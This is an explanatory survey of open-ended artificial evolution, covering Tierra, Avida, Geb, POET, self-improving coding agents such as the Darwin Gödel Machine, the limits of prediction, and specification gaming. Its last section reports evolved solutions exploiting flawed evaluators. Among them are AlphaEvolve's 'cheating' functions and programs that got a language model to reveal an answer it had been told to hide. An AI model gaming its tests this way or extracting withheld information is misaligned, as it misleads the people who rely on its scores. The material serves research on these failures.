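None of these measures can show that a system will never stop producing novelty. Channon's conditions require unbounded growth, but researchers see only part of the curve. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged by eye whether their curve had levelled off, which can easily mislead. For example, a quantity that grows as the logarithm of time never stops growing, but in the second half of a run of two million steps it grows only about 5%, so its graph would look almost flat.

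Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit. This is more consistent than judging by eye, but a curve that levels off after the run ends can fit the data as well as one that never does. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system open-ended up to a given time. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated world. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

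The choice of components can also change the result. ToLSim failed with genes as the components, but de Pinho and Sinapayen say it might pass with individuals or species. Its trait values have no upper limit, so a slightly higher speed counts as a new gene, although in Taylor's terms the change is only exploratory. Activity statistics could miss a more important change that altered what an existing gene does without producing a new one.

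*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) cites Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham's objection that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure chosen beforehand. Hughes and colleagues disagree, arguing that an outside observer makes measurement possible. Their observer can learn about new kinds of output but has to choose in advance how to measure its errors, so the objection still partly applies. According to Channon and colleagues, Stepney and Hickinbotham start with general measures such as evolutionary activity, then devise specific ones for the innovations that appear.

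A search that uses a measure as its target may find systems that score well without being open-ended. ASAL and multi-scale path divergence are both used this way. A high score from such a search is weak evidence of open-endedness, so researchers also need a test that the search didn't select for. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues ran one by confining their simulated systems to a small space early in a run. This changed the later behaviour of high-scoring systems by more than the usual variation between runs, an effect the search had not rewarded. For ASAL, people who don't know the scores could compare its top-ranked automata with randomly chosen ones.

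## Has any artificial system kept changing without settling?

Nobody has shown that an artificial system can keep producing new kinds of things indefinitely. Geb is the strongest candidate, and the only artificial system that Channon lists as meeting his three conditions. Other systems produced surprising things for a while, then repeated themselves, ran out of rewards or died out.

### Parasites in Tierra

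*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, started each run with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying errors and random bit flips introduced variation. Tierra has no fitness function. The programs compete for memory and processor time, and once memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them. It tends to delete older programs and those that make more errors first.

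A program in Tierra finds its own parts by searching for short marker patterns. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. Flipping one bit turns the first marker into the second. The mutated program then stops measuring itself too soon, at 45 instructions, so its offspring lack the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. Tierra prevents programs from overwriting each other but lets them run each other's code, so these offspring, which Ray called parasites, can reproduce by using a nearby program's copying routine.

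Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted them, and a parasite of 51 instructions then got round the resistance. More elaborate relationships followed:

| Program | Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | copies itself, and makes any parasite that runs its code copy it too |
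| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | reproduces only next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | sits between two social programs and captures the processor as control passes from one to the other |

Ray did not design any of these relationships. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left communities of close relatives. He argues that this relatedness allowed cooperation to evolve, and cheaters then invaded the cooperating groups.

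Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, were less eventful. He allocated processor time so that a program's length neither helped nor hurt it. Most programs stayed between 80 and 90 instructions long for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, depending on the run. Within another one or two million instructions, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. The communities then alternated between long stable periods and short chaotic ones, without settling at much larger or smaller sizes.

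Two communities died out soon after their programs grew longer still. Ray suspects the programs could no longer copy themselves accurately because he had not lowered the mutation rate as they grew. At his usual rates, an 80-instruction program averages 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, and a 1,000-instruction program averages 0.4 to 1.

### A complex function in Avida

Avida rewards its self-copying programs with extra processor time for performing logical operations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to study how evolution reaches a function that no single mutation of the ancestor could produce. The function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction available was "nand", which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. EQU needs at least five nands, and the shortest program for it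 that the researchers could write took 19 instructions.

They rewarded nine functions in all. Each multiplied a program's energy supply by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nands the function needs, so the simplest doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards also multiply one another. A program that performs all nine gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much energy as one of the same length that performs none. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

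| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU thus depended on rewards for simpler functions, but not on any particular one. The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tested more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million), so a shortage of attempts doesn't explain the result.

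The researchers also traced the full ancestry of one successful population. EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent. Eighteen of those steps had lowered fitness, so a search that rejected every harmful change could not have taken this route. One of the most harmful came immediately before EQU, disabling a simple function and cutting fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first program with EQU, the program lost EQU.

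This lineage performed all nine functions from its 306th step onwards. Avida rewarded no other functions, so after that the organisms could raise their fitness only by copying themselves more efficiently.

### Geb

Channon's Geb has neither a fitness function nor a list of rewards. Its agents live on a grid, and each has a neural network, grown from its genotype, that controls when it moves, turns, fights or reproduces. A network's success depends on the other agents, which keep changing.

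In a passage that Channon quotes, Bedau, Snyder and Packard suspected that no existing artificial system showed unbounded evolutionary dynamics. When Geb passed their activity test in 2001, Channon responded by looking for weaknesses in the test and found two. Geb also passed the revised test.

Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, later examined how complex the agents could become by varying the length of the world, which caps the population, and the maximum number of neurons per agent. The complexity of the most complex agent levelled off when he raised only one of these limits. But when he raised both, it kept increasing throughout the range he tested, in runs that took years and included billions of reproductions.

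However, complexity grew only as the logarithm of the lower of the two limits. If raising both limits from 100 to 1,000 adds a certain amount of complexity, adding the same amount again requires raising them to 10,000. Complexity in Geb may have no ceiling, but each further gain of that size requires a much larger increase in the limits than the last. The result also concerns only complexity, so it doesn't show that new kinds of behaviour keep appearing.

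### POET

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2019, evolves the tasks as well. Each task is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker. A few numbers describe the course, such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps. POET keeps a collection of courses, each paired with a neural network that controls the walker, and repeats these steps:

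1. Mutate courses on which the paired network already does well enough.
2. Discard new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current networks, and favour the most novel of the rest.
3. Improve each network on its own course with an evolution strategy.
4. Try networks on one another's courses, and replace a course's network if another does better.

The last step lets a skill learned on one course help on another. The same evolution strategy could not solve the hardest courses when it started from scratch, so the intermediate courses had served as stepping stones.

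Since the encoding had only a few kinds of obstacle, new courses eventually became variations on old ones. In a 2020 follow-up, the researchers used CPPNs to generate the ground instead, and counted how many new courses POET had created and later solved. The count levelled off with the original encoding but was still rising with CPPNs when the run ended. But the walker's body and its task of walking forward never changed.

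### Programs that rewrite their own code

Another way to avoid settling might be to let a system improve its own search method. Douglas Lenat tried this in the early 1980s with EURISKO, which stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could modify and test. But according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who judged the output and removed unproductive rules. Picbreeder's visitors had a similar role.

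Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system, the DGM, evolves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and the surrounding code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The DGM starts with one simple agent in its archive and repeats these steps:

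1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have the parent analyse the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent add the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen as a parent. That chance rises with the agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance is proportional to a weight equal to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 30, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be the next parent.

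Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. One successful change was a tool that could view selected lines and replace specific text instead of handling only whole files. Another was a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

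The improvements carried over to another model and between benchmarks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, rising from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations, and both did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to later agents never improved the editing. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder.

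The DGM could not alter the language model's weights, the benchmarks, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the researchers leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer one.

Later work suggests that the DGM also makes poor use of its archive, because each child learns only from its own line of descent. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, chose two parents at a time and gave each the code changes and test logs of both. With newer models and about the same number of evolved agents, this reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for a DGM-style system. Both systems switched to a stronger model for the last third of the run, so search alone doesn't account for their rise from 20.0%. Comparing the two final scores is fairer, and the difference supports the old argument that crossover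 can speed up a search by combining separate discoveries.

### Hyperagents

The DGM relies on the idea that an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own program. This may not be true of an agent that gets better at something else, such as writing poetry. The DGM's procedure for deciding what to improve is also fixed, and its designers wrote it for programming tasks.

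Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies both the task agent and itself. The researchers kept the DGM's archive and its way of choosing parents. They then tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on designing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians of five runs, on test tasks that the search had not used:

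| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from zero in paper review looks larger than it was because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Guessing would get about half right if acceptances and rejections were equally common. The hyperagents clearly beat the original DGM and both ablations, but their lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. On Polyglot they improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the DGM had.

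A further experiment tested whether the improvement procedure had improved. The researchers moved evolved hyperagents to a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the meta agent fixed for 50 iterations. The median gain was 0.630 with the evolved hyperagents and zero with the original one. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The evolved meta agents had added records of past scores and notes on what had worked, which are useful for almost any task.

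This is good evidence that the system learned something general about how to improve agents, but weaker evidence that the gains will keep compounding. Runs that started with transferred hyperagents had a head start, but it had mostly disappeared after 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing. Those runs reached 0.640, while runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, and the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

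Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, applied a similar design to writing optimisation algorithms. One agent edited the algorithm, and another rewrote that agent's instructions and its own. The best algorithm averaged 0.967 on a set of test functions, against 0.894 for the best human-designed competitor. The search had scored its candidates on the same functions, which may have favoured its algorithm. The result suggests that the design can work on other problems, but a comparison with human-designed algorithms can't show how much the self-editing contributed. The maximum score is 1, which means finding the known optimum every time, so these functions leave little room to measure further improvement.

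### Why do these systems settle?

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why artificial systems settle: a fixed environment, a fixed goal, a limited encoding and too little computing power. Some evidence supports each, but none explains every case.

Tierra's programs had little to exploit except each other, in a physical environment that Taylor describes as "very impoverished". Other organisms can make up for a poor environment if they keep changing. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* found that programs in Avida became more complex when they evolved alongside parasites than without them, because performing harder functions helped them escape the parasites. But coevolution lasts only while both sides survive, and in Tierra the hyper-parasites ended the original contest by driving the parasites to extinction.

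The clearest evidence on goals comes from Avida, where no population rewarded only for EQU evolved it. This shows the value of rewarding intermediate steps, but not that a system without a goal will keep changing. Tierra had no goal, yet its programs stayed about the same length for up to 1.44 billion instructions. A fixed goal does limit self-improving agents, because their benchmarks have a maximum score. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the hyperagents, much as POET does.

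POET's follow-up is the best evidence that the encoding matters, but the researchers also changed how they measured novelty, so the new encoding may not explain the whole difference. Being able to express more isn't sufficient, and it matters less than whether a few mutations can turn a working candidate into a better one. Ray notes that instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation. Python, in which both the DGM and the hyperagents are written, can too. Some parts of a system may also lie outside the encoding. Geb's agents, for example, can't evolve a new way of reproducing, because Channon's program handles reproduction for them.

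*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites Geb as evidence that computing power is at least part of the problem. It adds that individual processors are no longer getting much faster, so larger worlds will have to run on many processors at once. Tierra's long runs also support this explanation, since shorter ones would have ended before the jump to longer programs. But more computation doesn't make up for a badly chosen reward. The EQU-only populations tested more genotypes and still failed. In Geb, enlarging the world eventually stopped helping unless Channon also allowed more neurons, so removing one limit may expose another.

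Researchers disagree about whether something basic is still missing. In Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Thomas Sheppard, who works on Stanley's team there, says that transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough. His colleague Joel Lehman sees no necessary obstacle, because biological evolution has been hugely creative without any intelligence behind it. But evolution had a planet and billions of years, and if other artificial worlds grow in complexity as slowly as Geb, matching what evolution produced could take more computing power than anyone will ever have.

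## Can anyone predict what an evolutionary run will produce?

Ray wrote every rule in Tierra, but he didn't design the parasites that evolved in it. This can seem odd, because a computer follows its instructions exactly, so anyone who has read them all should be able to work out the result. People were arguing about whether that is true long before anyone ran a genetic algorithm.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

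In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, saying that it could not originate anything and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She also pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided that someone knew the steps, so she didn't mean that its users would already know the answers.

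Alan Turing (1950) considered a version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect. He attributed the objection to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The rules of a genetic algorithm fit into seven short steps, but working through one generation of the six-bit example took several paragraphs.

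Turing expected critics to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise was a creative act of his own and did the machine no credit. He answered that this is equally true when a person or a book surprises us. That is fair, but it makes surprise weak evidence of originality. Surprise can also come from the observer's own mistake, as in Turing's example of a careless guess about a voltage.

Turing had a better answer to Lovelace later in the same article. He proposed building a simple machine that could learn, teaching it, and then trying variants to see which learned best. He compared changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He predicted that the teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine, though he might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Evolved programs fit this description, because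 their makers can set up the search without anyone having to know the method it finds.

### Surprise and hindsight

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, whether from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. The same result may therefore surprise one researcher and not another.

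They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. A reader who learns how an evolved program works may think its author should have predicted it. Researchers could guard against this by writing down a forecast before each run.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of the 90 anecdotes that researchers sent in response to a call. The anecdotes are good evidence that such surprises occur in many laboratories, but we can't use them to estimate how common the surprises are, because researchers had little reason to report runs that went as expected.

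### Random draws and early accidents

Most evolutionary programs get their random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Two runs of the same program with the same seed will normally be identical. The result is therefore fixed from the start, but a researcher who knows the seed still has to run the program to find out what the result is.

Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers from its earlier outputs. His challenge applied to people who could see only the outputs. Someone with the program could calculate the next output, and researchers have the code of their own evolutionary systems.

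A language model adds a second source of chance because it usually picks its words partly at random. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) ran their FunSearch system several times on some problems to get their best results.

The effects of random draws may not average out in an evolving population the way they do over thousands of coin flips, because copying preserves accidents. Even without selection, one member's descendants eventually take over, and in a population of 200 each member has a 1 in 200 chance of being that ancestor. Selection can also preserve accidents, as it did with the hitchhiking zeros on the Royal Road function R1.

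In language-model-driven evolution, an early program goes into later prompts and influences what the model writes next. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes FunSearch as path-dependent for this reason.

### From genotype to phenotype

Knowing which mutations will occur might not be enough to predict their effects, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genotype. In Avida, for example, the complex function EQU depended on an earlier mutation that was harmful when it appeared. Someone testing each mutation separately would have judged that one a mistake.

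Testing combinations of mutations soon becomes impractical. A genotype with 100 sites that can each change in one way has 100 possible single mutations, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

The relation between genotype and phenotype can also make prediction easier. Georgiev and colleagues point out that many different programs may generate the same mathematical object. If a problem has a single best object, a successful run must end with that object, whichever of those programs it finds.

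### What undecidability rules out

According to Lehman and colleagues, computer scientists have shown that the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them. The classic result is Turing's 1936 proof that no single method can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, extended this result to adaptation. In their model, a system is adapted to its environment E at time n if

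K(E | Mₙ) ≤ ε,

where Mₙ is the system's state and K is the length of the shortest program that can work out E from that state. The number ε sets how long the program may be. For example, suppose E is the location of food on a grid. An organism is adapted if a short program can get the location from the information the organism carries. The system converges when it becomes adapted and stays that way.

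They then show that no algorithm can find the time of convergence for every system, even with complete information about its rules and starting state. The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds a system around it. While the program is running, the system's state is useless for working out E. Once the program stops, the state contains E. The system therefore converges only if the program stops, so we could use a general method for predicting convergence to determine which programs stop. Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

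Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call a system strongly open-ended if its complexity keeps growing without large drops. They use three measures of complexity, all of which treat random strings as simple, and show that under these measures no algorithm can calculate all the times at which a strongly open-ended system is adapted.

These theorems rule out a prediction method that works for all systems, but many particular systems are easy to predict. For example, theorists can calculate the average time the (1+1) EA needs to solve OneMax. The theorems also assume unlimited time and, for systems that never repeat, infinitely many possible states. We can find out whether a run will succeed within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

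A genetic algorithm with a fixed population size and string length has a finite number of possible populations. Four six-bit strings can form 766,480 different populations if their order doesn't matter, and a computer could calculate the exact probability of each one after any number of generations. With 100 strings of 100 bits, the number of possible populations has thousands of digits, so the same calculation is impossible in practice. Runs of this kind are hard to predict because of the amount of computation required, not because the problem is undecidable. Running the algorithm is often the way to find out what it will produce with the least computation.

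### Replaying evolution

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" from some point in the distant past. He thought the living world would turn out very different, but that nobody could do the experiment. Researchers can do small versions of it with microbes or digital organisms.

Bundy (2021), in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, describes evolution as a combination of adaptation, chance and history. Travisano and colleagues introduced a way to measure all three in an experiment with bacteria. They let 12 populations of *E. coli* evolve separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. They then took three clones from each population and let all 36 evolve on maltose for another 1,000.

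An invented example with two ancestors shows how the measurement works. The numbers are fitness scores.

| Ancestor | Its fitness | Fitness of three descendant populations | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 8, 9, 10 | 9 |

Adaptation is the overall change in the average, from 3 to 8.5. Chance is the spread among populations with the same ancestor, such as 7, 8 and 9. History is the difference between the two families, whose averages are one point apart. The ancestors were two points apart, so evolution in the new environment has erased half of the original difference. (A proper analysis also allows for the fact that two averages of three would differ somewhat by luck.)

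Evolution on maltose largely erased the fitness differences that had built up among the bacteria on glucose. Later experiments on other microbes and on digital organisms found a similar pattern. Adaptation has the most influence on traits under strong selection, while chance and history matter more for other traits.

How much history matters also depends on how much the environment changes. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami moved populations of digital organisms to new environments. Adaptation mattered most when the new environment was unlike the old one. When the two were more alike, the populations adapted more slowly and history mattered more.

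Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, tested whether a longer evolutionary history is harder to overcome. They started ten Avida populations from one organism that could copy itself but could not perform any logical functions. The populations evolved separately for 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), or about 66,000 generations on average, in an environment that rewarded 38 functions.

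The researchers took the most common genotype from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. Each of these 30 genotypes founded ten new populations in each of two environments, which makes 600 populations in all. The "overlapping" environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the "orthogonal" environment rewarded only the new ones. After another 100,000 updates, the contributions to fitness compared as follows:

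| New environment | After 20,000 updates of history | After 500,000 updates of history |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | adaptation several times as large as history | history as large as adaptation, or slightly larger |
| Orthogonal | adaptation larger than history | adaptation still larger than history |

In the orthogonal environment, the effect of adaptation exceeded that of even the longest history within a few thousand updates, but in the overlapping environment it had not done so by the end of the experiment. For all ten original populations, a longer history reduced the gains from adaptation more in the overlapping environment than in the orthogonal one. If the environments made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 500 experiments.

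Genome length, which was under little or no selection, depended mostly on chance and history in both environments. It showed little consistent tendency to rise or fall.

The ten original populations had the same ancestor and the same environment, so the differences that count as history in this experiment arose by chance and were then preserved by selection and copying. Knowing the ancestor would therefore help most in forecasting fitness when the new task rewards abilities the ancestor already has. However, Bundy and colleagues measured only fitness and genome length, and two populations with the same fitness may perform different functions, or perform the same ones in different ways.

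### Success rates

Researchers can often estimate how likely a run is to succeed, even if they can't predict its course. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives results for repeated runs of FunSearch. Several of these results concern admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into larger ones.

| Result | Runs that achieved it |
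|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, a new record | 4 of 140 |
| Full-size admissible set in 12 dimensions | 3 of 5 |
| Full-size symmetric admissible set in 15 dimensions | 2 of 5 |
| Any admissible set that improved the best known bound | 15 of 15 |
| A packing rule better than two standard ones | 10 of 10 |

The record cap set appeared in about 2.9% of runs. If that is the true rate and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 runs finds it is

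1 − (136/140)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.77.

Raising this chance to 95% would take 104 runs. However, the forecast depends on an estimated success rate that is uncertain because it is based on only four successes. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.8% to 7%, so the chance of at least one success in 50 runs could be anywhere from about 33% to 97%. The calculation also doesn't predict what the cap set will look like.

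Peran and colleagues treat the success rate of 4 in 140 as part of a "reproducibility crisis". This seems too harsh for a mathematical construction, because anyone can check that no three of the 512 points lie on a line, however many runs it took to find them. The low success rate matters more for cost. The researchers estimated that one of their admissible-set experiments would cost $800–$1,400 to repeat with an open model. A cap set success takes 35 runs on average, so it would cost $28,000–$49,000 if each run cost the same.

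Peran and colleagues also ask researchers to report the results of all their runs, not only the best, which would make methods easier to compare. For example, FunSearch normally shows its language model two earlier programs at a time. This version found the full 15-dimensional set in two of five runs, and a version that showed only one program found it in one of five. If both versions had a 30% chance of success in each run, the first would still succeed in more runs than the second in about 36% of such comparisons.

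### Scores, time and cost

Final scores can vary very little from run to run. The packing rules in the table are for fitting items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. Over ten runs, FunSearch's rules wasted an average of 0.44% of bins, give or take 0.11 percentage points, compared with 4.20% and 3.90% for the two standard rules. A user could be fairly confident that another run would produce a much better rule than either, without knowing what that rule would be.

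Georgiev and colleagues measured how the number of parallel threads affects the time AlphaEvolve takes to make a discovery. They chose an inequality that is quick to evaluate and averaged the results of 100 experiments with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10, and 10 with 20. The results were noisy, but runs with 20 threads consistently beat the best published bound much sooner than runs with 2.

The faster runs also needed more calls to the language model in total. Suppose doubling the threads cuts the time from ten hours to six. The system makes calls twice as fast for 60% as long, so it makes 20% more of them. If every call had the same chance of success, regardless of earlier calls, doubling the threads would halve the average time and leave the average number of calls unchanged. The extra calls are probably needed because some improvements build on earlier ones, so they can't all happen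 at once.

On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but cost about 15 times less per unit of input and 30 times less per unit of output. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model would cost roughly 7–13% as much overall. Georgiev and colleagues add that the difference in calls tends to be larger on harder problems, so this estimate may not apply elsewhere.

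### When the form is predictable too

The form of a solution is usually harder to predict than its score, but FunSearch's admissible sets are an exception. All three of the full sets it found in 12 dimensions were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. If each run had picked a full set at random, the chance of getting three symmetric sets would have been less than one in a million.

The encoding probably explains much of it. FunSearch evolves short programs, and a short program can describe a symmetric object by applying one rule to several parts. Most irregular objects need a longer description. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this is why searching among programs favours simple, structured objects.

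Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed the symmetry when they read one of the winning programs, which treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, and two of five runs found a full set in 15 dimensions. FunSearch had not found one without this restriction.

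## Why do evolved systems pass the test and still fail at the task?

A run can reach its target score and still produce something useless. Selection uses only the score the evaluator gives each candidate, so a candidate that does the task and one that gets the same score through an oversight in the test are equally likely to become parents.

A long search can exploit even a small oversight in the test. Suppose a flaw gives one design in a million a perfect score. An engineer who tries ten designs has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a design. A search that samples ten million designs at random has a 99.995% chance, and selection then copies the design that benefits from the flaw. Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, so a search may well find the loophole first.

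These failures have three main causes:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness | The fitness function rewards something other than the task, even if the evaluator computes it perfectly. | A "jumping" creature that topples over |
| Flawed evaluator | The fitness function describes the task, but the evaluator computes it wrongly. | An aircraft brake whose enormous force registers as zero |
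| Fit to the test cases | The score is correct for the cases tested, but the candidate fails on others. | A network that relies on food and poison taking turns |

### Jumping, braking and eating

All three examples come from Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height of the block that had started lowest. The new winners were long poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air, which improved their scores nearly tenfold without any jumping.

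In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that brakes planes as they land on an aircraft carrier. His fitness function penalised stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied forces too large for the computer's number format, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

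In the third case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing its last response. On a random sequence with equal amounts of each, that rule would be right only half the time. Randomising the order solved the problem.

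Changing the test cases doesn't always work easily. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication so that he could study something else. He measured each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

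Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the real population and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

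The anecdotes show that all three causes occur in real research, but a selection that Lehman and colleagues call "greatest hits" can't give a failure rate. Their impression is that the most common surprise in the field is probably selecting for something other than what one intended. The collection may also underrepresent failures that are hard to notice, such as a slightly inflated score, which is harder to spot than a creature on video that falls over instead of jumping.

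### The same failures with language models

Language models propose more sensible changes than random mutation does, but selection still depends only on the score. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. In their first problem, they asked it for a mathematical function whose score the evaluator estimated by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score.

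They had similar trouble when the evaluator checked a condition only at selected points instead of at every point. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere else. A finer grid doesn't solve this, because −sin²(100πx) passes the same check at 101 evenly spaced points.

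Restricting the candidates is more reliable. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried their first problem again, they would allow only step functions with limited heights and steps of fixed width. For such functions, the scored quantity changes linearly between grid points, so the evaluator can always find its lowest value by checking only those points.

Using a language model inside the evaluator creates another weak point. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified a hidden function by asking simple questions of a cheap model that had been given the answer. The researchers had instructed the model never to reveal the function, but some questions led it to do so, and the highest-scoring programs came to be those that quickly got it to reveal the answer. Limiting the model to "yes" and "no" stopped this, although it still often answered wrongly.

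In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language-model-driven evolution on ten problems in computer systems. One was to balance the load in a mixture-of-experts model, a language model made up of many smaller networks, called experts, that each handle part of the input. The program had to decide how many copies of each expert to run and which processors to put them on. One candidate achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. Another problem was to send data between cloud services cheaply, and one candidate cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. In both cases the score left out a requirement that any engineer would have taken for granted.

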